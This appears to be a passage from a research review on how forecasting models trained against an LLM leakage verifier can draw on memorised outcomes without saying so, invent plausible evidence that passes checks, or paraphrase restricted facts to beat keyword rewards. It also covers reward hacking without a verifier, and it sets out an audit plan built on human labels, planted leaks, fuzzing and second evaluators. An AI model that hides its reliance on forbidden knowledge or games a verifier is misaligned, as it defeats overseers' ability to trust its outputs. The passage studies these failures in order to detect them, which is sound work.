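The relationship is closest when a model checks its own writing. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Tell*, describe Self-Steered Reasoner, a method for mathematics problems that a model has failed to solve in 64 attempts. The forbidden information is the final answer, and the method works as follows:

1. The model reads one of its failed attempts and a reference solution, then writes a hint that identifies the mistake and suggests a direction.
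2. The same model, with its parameters unchanged, judges whether the hint reveals too much.
3. A program searches the hint for the exact answer. If the hint fails either check, Wu and colleagues discard it.
4. The model continues its attempt with the hint, and correct solutions become training data.

A model that misses a giveaway when it writes a hint may well miss it again when it judges the hint. The string search does not have that weakness, but it finds only the exact answer, so if the answer is 42, a hint containing "6 × 7" would pass.

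Wu and colleagues use three measures other than this screen to report how much the resulting solutions depend on the reference: how much text a solution shares with the reference, how much it raises the probability that the model would recite the reference, and how often it contains telltale phrases from a list. In one experiment on 197 problems, they gave the model the same screened hints in two conditions, one of which restricted it to tokens to which it would have given a probability above 2 per cent without the hint.

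| Measure | Unrestricted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Text shared with the reference (%) | 76.46 | 41.97 |
| Effect on the probability of reciting the reference (%) | 10.94 | 4.25 |
| Telltale phrases per solution | 25.44 | 0.02 |
| Correct solutions (%) | 68.6 | 5.7 |

Every hint had passed both checks, yet the unrestricted solutions contained an average of 25 telltale phrases, so screening the hints evidently did not keep signs of them out of the solutions. The restriction almost eliminated the phrases, but the other two measures fell by much less. A developer who counted only the phrases would conclude that the problem was solved. Some shared text is inevitable because correct solutions to the same problem resemble each other, but the conclusion can still depend heavily on which signs of leakage a developer counts.

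The final test in this study used new competition problems without hints, so a giveaway in a training hint could not help the model solve them. After training on the solutions from the full method, which repeats the correction for several rounds, the model solved 66.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.9 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning alone. A backtest such as TEMPO's lacks this safeguard, because the policy still has whatever it remembers about the outcomes.

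### Old evidence for a remembered outcome

A model might remember that one of five companies had the best return, rank it first, and justify the choice with revenue growth from before the cutoff. Every claim would be permissible, so even a perfect claim checker would find no leaks. But the forecast would still depend on knowledge from after the cutoff, which is leakage under the effect-based definition in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*.

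Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models "may silently draw on" such knowledge. Their own measure, which weights each claim by its influence, does not capture it. They estimate influence by running the model with different subsets of its claims, and the contributions add up as follows:

sum of all contributions = score with all claims − score with no claims

If the model scores 0.90 from memory without any claims and 0.92 with all of them, only the 0.02 difference counts as the claims' contribution. The leakage rate therefore reflects the claims behind that 0.02 and is unaffected by the memory behind the 0.90. TimeSPEC has a similar gap, because its last step instructs the model to use only the surviving claims but doesn't remove its memory.

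The best evidence that this happens comes from models given only an instruction to ignore later knowledge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models more than 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and told them to use nothing from after 1 January 2023. Some outcomes were known before any of the models' training data ended, so the models could have memorised them. The others became known only after all nine models' training data ended. The instruction worsened scores on the first group, as intended, but closed only 48 per cent of the gap to the second. The figure was 91 per cent for business questions and 33 per cent for politics.

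Differences in difficulty could explain some of the remaining gap, so Li, Wang and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that quarter, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. DeepSeek had no such advantage on questions that neither model could have memorised, where it scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21. This is good evidence of memorisation, but it covers only two models and one quarter. The paper also gives two different end dates for DeepSeek's data, December 2024 and January 2025.

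When the models reasoned step by step under the cutoff instruction, more than 98 per cent of their explanations contained no reference to later events, so a checker that looked only for such references would have passed nearly all of them. Yet the models' Brier scores were better on the questions they could have memorised, by an average of 0.067 for ordinary models and 0.097 for models trained with reinforcement learning to reason.

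Li, Wang and colleagues did not test models trained with TEMPO, which might behave differently. But TEMPO's reward could strengthen the habit. Suppose all 12 outputs in a group are clean, but three of them rely on memory for the ranking. Those three have an accuracy score of 0.9 and the other nine have 0.5. If the outputs are otherwise equal, the three get an advantage of +1.66 each and the others get −0.55. Training then makes the use of memory more probable, although the verifier has made no mistake. The accuracy reward depends on known outcomes, so a remembered ranking gets the same accuracy reward as an equally accurate one reached by good reasoning.

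A model could also leak what it remembers by inventing evidence. If it made up better figures for companies that it remembered as winners, its reasoning would look sound and every claim would pass the verifier. Zhang and Stadie print forecasts for five energy companies in which the untrained model reported that Occidental Petroleum's revenue had fallen by 14 per cent in the third quarter of 2019, while the model trained with TEMPO reported a rise of 10 per cent. At least one of these figures must be wrong, but both have acceptable dates. The trained model then ranked the companies in the order of the revenue growth it had listed. It does not seem to have invented figures to fit remembered results here, since it ranked Occidental second and the company finished last.

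The forecast of Patty Mills's contract is harder to interpret. The trained model predicted 6 million dollars a year, within 1 per cent of the true figure, even though it got his scoring average and number of championships wrong. Zhang and Stadie attribute the accuracy to knowledge from before the cutoff. Memory of the contract would also explain it, but the untrained model predicted 11 million, which suggests that it could not easily recall the figure.

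### Genuine forecasting or a different test?

Zhang and Stadie's main evidence for genuine forecasting is that the trained models score above a "zero-knowledge" floor, which is the untrained models' score on the control set. For Qwen3 on stocks, the trained model scores 0.625 and the floor is 0.476. They also conclude from the control results that a model "cannot predict outcomes absent from its parameters". If so, an obvious alternative explanation for better scores on outcomes that may be in its parameters is that the model uses its memory of them without saying so.

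The comparison changes the model as well as the questions. The untrained models' scores on the main test make it possible to separate these two changes:

| Task and model | Untrained, control set | Untrained, main test | Trained, main test | Share of the gap present before training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks, Qwen3 | 0.476 | 0.584 | 0.625 | 72 |
| Stocks, Qwen3.5 | 0.497 | 0.690 | 0.630 | 145 |
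| Salaries, Qwen3 | 0.454 | 0.607 | 0.658 | 75 |
| Salaries, Qwen3.5 | 0.549 | 0.558 | 0.631 | 11 |
| Legal, Qwen3 | 0.707 | 0.757 | 0.804 | 52 |
| Legal, Qwen3.5 | 0.647 | 0.675 | 0.741 | 30 |

For stocks, most or all of the gap existed before TEMPO training began. The share for Qwen3.5 exceeds 100 per cent because its score fell during training. The untrained models also cited more leaked claims, so part of their advantage may have come from open leakage that training later removed. Unstated memory or easier questions could explain the rest.

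The test and control questions differ in the periods and events they cover. The stock test covers six months around the start of the pandemic, when some companies' fortunes diverged sharply, while the control set covers only February and March 2026. The salary test covers basketball players who changed teams as free agents, while the control deals are 13 late signings in baseball, nine trade-deadline acquisitions in ice hockey, and four trades and franchise tags in American football. A franchise tag is a one-year offer that keeps a player with his team. The legal control cases are appellate rulings from ten days in 2026, while the main test draws on ten years of cases.

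Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.75 on the legal control set. Both untrained models scored less than that, so the control score is not a meaningful floor.

Another result makes it doubtful that training taught Qwen3 to forecast stocks in general. On the questions that Zhang and Stadie held back to monitor training, which came from the same periods as the training questions, its score went from 0.486 to 0.495, where a random ranking would average 0.5. These questions were also about past events, so the model had no general ability to recall stock returns either. The cause of the rise to 0.625 seems to be specific to the start of the pandemic. The model might have remembered which companies did well, or the differences between companies might have been easier to predict from older evidence, but we can't tell which from the scores.

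Scores on the monitoring questions about salaries rose from 0.634 to 0.687 for Qwen3 and from 0.536 to 0.686 for Qwen3.5. Genuine learning is more plausible here, because a model can learn what contracts are usually worth without remembering any particular one. If the trained models learned this, they should also do better on contracts signed after their training data ended, but Zhang and Stadie report control scores only for the untrained models.

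## Which independent checks would reveal a faulty verifier?

People can find the leaks a verifier misses most directly by dating a random sample of the claims it passed. Checking 300 claims can show that few passed claims leak, but it does not establish what share of leaks the verifier misses. Developers can measure that share with less effort by planting leaks, though only for the kinds of leak they have thought of. No check of written claims can expose a forecast that relies on memory without saying so, so developers also have to test the model's scores.

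### Human labels on a random sample

Labellers need to check a random sample of passed claims as well as flagged ones, because checking only flagged claims shows how many flags are false alarms but not how many leaks the verifier missed. They should look up when each fact first became public, and should not see the verifier's verdict until they have finished.

*OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasting models, includes an audit of 10,000 web search results that had already passed a date filter. OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol flagged 137 of them as leaks. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a random sample of 1,000 of the remaining results. The paper adopts 1.37 per cent as the leakage rate, but warns that the audit does not prove a miss rate of zero.

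We can calculate how many leaks such an audit could overlook. If a share *u* of the passed items leak, a random sample of *n* contains none with probability (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *u* that makes this probability 5 per cent:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

With 1,000 clean results, the limit is 0.3 per cent, which allows about 30 missed leaks among the 9,863 results that GPT 6.1 Sol passed. Its miss rate could therefore be as high as 30 ÷ (30 + 137), or 18 per cent.

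The miss rate is so much higher than 0.3 per cent because the two figures have different denominators. The leak rate among passed claims divides the missed leaks by all passed claims, nearly all of which are clean. The miss rate divides them by the leaks alone:

miss rate = missed leaks ÷ (missed leaks + caught leaks)

Suppose a policy lists 10,000 claims and the verifier flags 250 of them, all correctly. The table shows what a developer could conclude if labellers found no leaks in a random sample of the other 9,750.

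| Passed claims checked | Highest leak rate among passed claims (%) | Most leaks missed | Highest miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 | 927 | 79 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 288 | 54 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 97 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 29 | 10 |

When the verifier catches fewer leaks, a clean sample limits its possible miss rate less tightly. If it had flagged only 60 claims, as it would at the lowest leakage rate in TEMPO's results, the same clean sample of 300 would allow a miss rate as high as 62 per cent.

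A random sample of 30 passed claims is often too small to reveal a poor verifier. If TEMPO's verifier missed half of all leaks in Qwen3's stock forecasts, about 1.9 per cent of the passed claims would leak, by the correction formula given earlier. A sample of 30 would then contain no leaks 57 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for a sample of 300. Finding one leak among the 300, rather than none, would raise the upper limit on the leakage rate from 1.0 to 1.6 per cent.

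These limits assume that the claims are independent, but claims from the same forecast often are not. Ignoring this can greatly change the result. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to predict what short programs print and tested it on 889 programs built from 25 templates. When the analysis treated every program as independent, it found that the last round of training improved the model in all four repetitions. After accounting for similarities between programs from the same template, it found an improvement in only one or two.

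TEMPO's stock test has 100 forecasts, so a sample of 300 claims would include three from each. If claims from the same forecast have a correlation of 0.2, the sample is equivalent to 300 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.2), or about 214, independent claims, and the upper limit rises to 1.4 per cent.

The main drawback is the labour. At five minutes per claim, labelling 300 claims takes 25 hours. The labellers also need a precise definition of a leak, because published ones differ. *OracleProto* defines a leak by when the event happened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) also includes facts that were secret at the cutoff and came out later. Suppose a company's quarter ended on 30 September, the cutoff was 10 October and the company announced its results on 25 October. The revenue figure probably wouldn't be a leak under the first definition but would be under the second, which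 is closer to TEMPO's.

### Planted leaks with known dates

A developer can also measure the verifier's miss rate directly by planting claims with known publication dates and counting how many of the leaks it fails to flag. A measured miss rate of 20 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 29 per cent if the test uses 100 planted leaks, and 10 to 37 per cent if it uses 30.

For TEMPO, the planted leaks need false dates from before the cutoff, because the program settles undated claims and correctly dated ones without the LLM. The developer should mix the leaks with ordinary claims, since a batch full of leaks might change the verifier's behaviour. The same test would also measure false alarms if it included permissible facts published shortly before the cutoff.

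Schröder's system applies a similar check to verifiers that are programs. Before a generated test can grade software repairs, it must reject every one of up to 32 deliberately broken versions of the software. If the 32 versions were a random sample of possible faults, a test that rejected them all could still miss up to 9 per cent of such faults.

In software testing, fuzzing is an automated search for failures in which a program generates many variants of an input and keeps those that produce a wrong result. For a leakage verifier, the program could move a false date one day at a time, replace an exact figure with a vague phrase or split one fact across two claims. A developer can fuzz the verifier before training and repair the weaknesses found. The share of variants that get past the verifier is not its miss rate, because the search looks for failures. Fuzzing also doesn't show which weakness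 the policy will exploit, because that depends partly on how often the policy produces that kind of claim.

Planted leaks take little effort to make once the developer has a source of dated facts. But a trained policy may leak in ways nobody planted, so testing the verifier on planted leaks cannot replace checking a sample of the policy's own claims.

### Results for each kind of claim

An overall leak rate among passed claims can hide a weakness in one kind of claim. Suppose quarterly results make up 20 per cent of the passed claims, and 5 per cent of those results leak, compared with 0.5 per cent of the other claims. The overall leak rate is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 1.4 per cent, which doesn't show that quarterly results leak ten times as often as the rest.

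Estimating the leakage rate for each kind of claim takes more labels than estimating the overall rate. Zhang and Stadie's version of TimeSPEC sorts claims into seven kinds: events, measurements, publications, outcomes, consequences of outcomes, background facts and definitions. Dividing 300 labels equally among them gives about 43 each. If none of the 43 claims of one kind leaks, up to 6.7 per cent of that kind could still leak. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent for every kind would take 2,100 labels, so a developer should concentrate on the claims most likely to affect the forecast, such as contract terms or company results. If the sample contains extra claims of one kind, the overall rate has to weight each kind by its true share.

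People should do the sorting, because an LLM that misdates a claim may also put it in the wrong category. Vague claims should have their own category, but they are not always a sign of evasion. Zhang and colleagues, for example, instruct their forecaster to describe a fact in words when unsure of the exact figure.

The same breakdown can reveal false alarms on one kind of permissible evidence. It misses evidence that the policy has already stopped using, so the developer also has to compare the mix of claims before and after training.

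### Repeated audits during training

An audit of the untrained policy's claims can soon be out of date, because in TEMPO's first version the kind of evidence the policy produced changed within 50 steps. Each new audit needs outputs from the current policy. Repeating the planted test on the same claims is useful only if the verifier may have changed, which can happen when a developer accesses it through an outside provider.

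Detecting a change takes larger samples than ruling out a high rate. If the leak rate among passed claims rises from 1 to 3 per cent, samples of 300 taken before and after the rise would contain about 3 and 9 leaks, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. Samples of 1,000 would contain about 10 and 30, a difference much less likely to arise by chance.

The developer should also test a repaired verifier on claims other than those that exposed its faults. Suppose a verifier misses each leak at random 30 per cent of the time. If the developer collects the missed leaks and runs the same verifier on them again, it will catch about 70 per cent of them without having improved.

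Schröder's results show a much larger gain on the original test than on a fresh one. The original test consisted of programs the untrained model had failed to predict. After one round of training, the number correct rose from 12 to between 92 and 131 out of 889. On a fresh test of 2,340 programs, accuracy rose only from 8.3 to 8.7 per cent, which could be chance.

A separate program, which Schröder calls the examiner, holds the test and returns only totals to the training system, so the training system cannot learn from individual test answers. A leakage audit could do the same, keeping the labels from both the policy and the verifier. This arrangement would not make the audit fully independent, because the same people operated Schröder's examiner and training system.

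### A second evaluator from another developer

A second LLM can check every claim, which is usually impractical for people. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), two judges from different developers, Flash and Grok, audited 2,272 search results. Flash wrongly flagged general climate information as if it described the weather after the cutoff, but Grok passed it. Grok wrongly flagged a page because a link title mentioned a future date, although the page contained no later information, and Flash kept it. The paper attributes such errors to the difficulty of distinguishing an observed event from a scheduled or generic one.

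Disagreements show people where to look. They also give a rough estimate of the number of leaks that both judges missed. Suppose people confirm 250 leaks flagged by the training verifier and 300 flagged by a second evaluator, with 150 appearing in both sets. If the two miss leaks independently, then

total leaks = 250 × 300 ÷ 150 = 500

and the training verifier missed half of them. But the estimate is too low if the judges share a blind spot. If another 200 leaks were of a kind neither could detect, the true total would be 700 and the miss rate 64 per cent. The failure of the five-judge vote described earlier shows that judges from different developers can share many errors, so people still need to sample the claims that both judges passed.

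The second evaluator will be more useful if it has information the first lacked. The judge prompt in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* includes the question's actual outcome, which should make it easier to recognise evidence that gives the answer away. For TEMPO, the second evaluator should also have web search and read the whole output, including the free-form thinking. The *Temporal Leakage* prompt gives a score of zero to later information that would not affect the forecast, whereas TEMPO's measure counts every late claim.

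### Is a precision of 0.9 enough?

Schröder's system lets an LLM judge grade only after calibration shows a precision of at least 0.9, and never lets it grade its own model's output. The judge's verdict also ranks below checks such as running a program, and the system uses only the strongest type of verdict available. Under that principle, a court's published ruling date would override an LLM's opinion.

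The rule that a judge must not grade its own model removes one source of bias, and TEMPO already complies, since Gemini judges Qwen. But the precision threshold is poorly suited to checking a leakage verifier. Precision is the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct. If a positive verdict means "this claim leaks", the auditor in *OracleProto* had a precision of 1.0, yet its miss rate could have been as high as 18 per cent. If it means "this claim is clean", a verifier that passed every claim would score 0.95 if 5 per cent of them leaked.

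A leakage verifier needs separate limits on misses and false alarms, preferably for each important kind of claim. Schröder's main experiments use a program interpreter as the verifier, so they provide no evidence on whether 0.9 is high enough for an LLM judge in training.

### Dated sources and code

For some claims, a program can look up a recorded date instead of relying on the LLM's opinion. Court databases give the day of a ruling, and price histories give the closing price for each day. These look-ups would catch misdated claims and many invented ones, with little work per claim once the developer has connected the databases. A price check has to use the prices published on the day, because the adjusted prices in TEMPO's data can change after later share splits and dividends. Claims that the databases don't cover still need a different check.

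The cutoff dates need checking too. Zhang and Stadie say theirs come from official databases and are not approximations. But for the salary task, a search-enabled LLM looked up when players signed, in batches of 15. When a search failed, they used the opening date of free agency, which for baseball was 1 December of the previous year. If a player signed in February, that cutoff is about two months too early, and permissible evidence from those months would count as leaked. If he signed on 20 November, the cutoff is 11 days too late, and the terms of his contract would not count as leaked. Their automated check of all 3,713 questions tests only the format and range of the dates, so it would not detect either mistake.

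Code can also set the reward itself. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, train models to share only information that suits the situation. An assistant booking a medical appointment, for example, should give the patient's name but not full insurance details. GPT-4 wrote about 700 examples and labelled keywords in each as required or restricted. A program then computes

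reward = share of required keywords present − share of restricted keywords present

or −1 if the response breaks the format. A response with every required keyword and one of two restricted ones gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it expresses the restricted fact in other words, the program finds no match and the reward rises to 1.

The first evaluation was closely related to this reward. Lan and colleagues again counted keywords, this time on 73 new examples from the same GPT-4 process. The share of responses with no restricted keywords rose from 46.9 to 75.0 per cent for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. A model that had learned to paraphrase secrets would also have improved on this test.

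The second evaluation is more independent. It uses PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark that tests what AI assistants disclose when they act, and the leakage rate there fell by up to 40 per cent. Human annotations can establish which facts are private, but someone or something must still judge whether a new response reveals them. A developer should therefore check both who wrote the annotations and who or what judged the responses.

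### Models trained only on earlier text

A model that has never seen text from after the cutoff cannot remember the outcome. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes two series of such models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, and reports only modest bias from later knowledge when models predict share returns from news. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) adds versions that follow instructions, including one whose training text ends in 1999. It suggests comparing them with ordinary models of a similar size, but acknowledges that restricting the training data makes them weaker. The performance gap between the two can therefore overstate leakage.

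A comparison within one family of models avoids much of this problem. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models, each on web pages collected up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. The models classified 61,290 news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. In one condition, the model judging each headline had data ending in the year before the headline. In the other, the 2024 model judged every headline.

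A rise of one standard deviation in the model's rating was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher in the first condition and 0.330 points higher in the second. The figure for an ordinary Llama model with 3 billion parameters was 0.295, so comparing model families would have suggested that later knowledge made almost no difference.

These models have serious limits for a backtest like TEMPO's. They scored 23 to 24 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge where guessing gives 25. They may be unable to produce a structured forecast with eight or more dated claims. Their cutoffs fall a year apart, so for a question with a cutoff of 1 December 2019, the latest safe model is the one for 2018, which lacks 11 months of permissible evidence. Training each model took about 2,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, so training one for every cutoff is impractical.

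The existing models could still help in two ways. A developer could ask one of them to list simple facts for the 2019 questions, then pass the list to TEMPO's verifier. Anything the verifier flagged would be either a false alarm or something the model had invented, because the model could not remember later events. This would measure false alarms on the same historical period as the main test, which the 2026 control set cannot do. The developer could also rank the companies by the headline ratings to test whether the early pandemic period was easier to predict from older evidence.

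### Tests for silent memory

An easier test of memory is to remove the evidence. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives a model only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date. The probability that the model answers anything other than "unknown" drops sharply for dates after its training data end. If a policy trained with TEMPO could still rank companies from their names and a date alone, its memory could explain its forecasts even if every claim was free of leakage. If it could not, that would be weaker evidence against memory, since the policy might recall more when it reasons at length.

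Hiding the names is another option, but the results can be hard to interpret. *Reading or Remembering?* cites a study in which trading on GPT's reading of headlines worked better when the researchers removed the names from the headlines, even for periods the model could have memorised. Evidently, the names distracted the model more than its memory helped it.

Questions about events after the training cutoff remain the clearest test, if the cutoff date is right. *Reading or Remembering?* notes that the effective cutoff often differs from the reported one. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, calls the reported cutoff a coarse proxy and excludes any question that was already open by then. TEMPO's control set has no such margin for Qwen3.5, because the control questions start on 1 February 2026 and Zhang and Stadie put the model's knowledge cutoff at approximately February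 2026.

### Why methods without a verifier do not solve the problem

Some training methods need no verifier, but they reward qualities other than the absence of leakage. In VeriFree, which Zhou and colleagues propose, the policy writes its reasoning and a program appends the reference answer. The reward is the probability the policy assigns to that answer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 67.2 per cent after this training and 65.9 per cent after training with an LLM verifier. The smallest model did equally well with both methods.

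Checking a verifier against reference answers works when each question has a known answer, preferably a short one. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with answers of fewer than seven tokens. No such reference exists for "contains no leakage", because many different forecasts can be clean. The actual outcome cannot serve as the reference, because it would favour leakage. If clean reasoning gives the outcome a probability of 0.40 and reasoning with a leaked fact gives it 0.95, a reward based on that probability is more than twice as high for the leaking version.

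*Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (Wen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses no reference answer. Its method, VIGOR, measures how strongly the policy's parameters would have to shift to make an output more probable. It ranks eight outputs and gives the highest reward to those that need the smallest shift. On mathematics, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 42.6 to 69.8, compared with 67.1 when the reward came from correct answers.

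That reward favours outputs that already fit the model, and a remembered outcome may fit it very well. Because the outputs are ranked against each other, one gets the highest reward even if all eight leak. Removing the verifier also does not prevent reward hacking. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, outputs grew much longer and accuracy collapsed without a correction for length.

### An audit plan for a run like TEMPO's

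The following plan is for one model and one task, starting with the cheapest checks. The thresholds and labour estimates are suggestions.

1. **Score the trained policy on new events.** The three existing control sets contain 216 questions in total, and each forecast needs one model call. Replace questions that were open before the model's training data ended, and add later ones that match the main test, such as basketball contracts from summer 2026. Run the untrained model on the same questions. If training does not improve the score there, the higher score on past events is weak evidence of better forecasting.

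2. **Test the verifier before training.** Send it the same 1,000 claims twice in different batches to see how often its verdicts change. Then add 200 planted leaks with falsely early dates, 50 from each of four important kinds of claim, and 200 permissible facts from just before the cutoff. Revise the verifier if it misses more than 10 leaks of any kind, and retest it on new examples. Ten misses out of 50 give a confidence interval of 11 to 33 per cent, safely below the 50 per cent at which TEMPO's gate can start to reward a helpful leak.

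3. **Check dates against records.** Look up share prices, company results and rulings by program. Have a person confirm a sample of cutoff dates, including every date that came from a failed search.

4. **Run a second evaluator on the final outputs.** Use a model from another developer with web search, and give it the outcome and the whole output. The stock test would need roughly 1,000 searches if each forecast lists about ten claims. People should then examine every disagreement.

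5. **Have people label claims from before and after training.** For each version of the policy, label all flagged claims and 300 randomly chosen passed ones, three from each of the 100 test forecasts. The two samples of passed claims would take about 50 hours. Report the leak rate among passed claims, the estimated miss rate and the results by kind of claim, each with its uncertainty.

6. **Repeat the human audit during training.** Fresh samples of 300 at steps 25, 50 and 100 would take another 75 hours. If the leak rate among passed claims seems to be rising, enlarge the samples to 1,000 before relying on the verifier's scores to choose a version.

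7. **Train again with a different verifier.** One run on the stock or salary task takes six to eight hours on four parallel workers, but a fair comparison needs several runs with each verifier, and every policy needs the same human audit. If the policies leak in different ways, the choice of verifier probably shaped what they learned. If they leak in the same way, the cause could be a blind spot that both verifiers share or a habit the model had before training.
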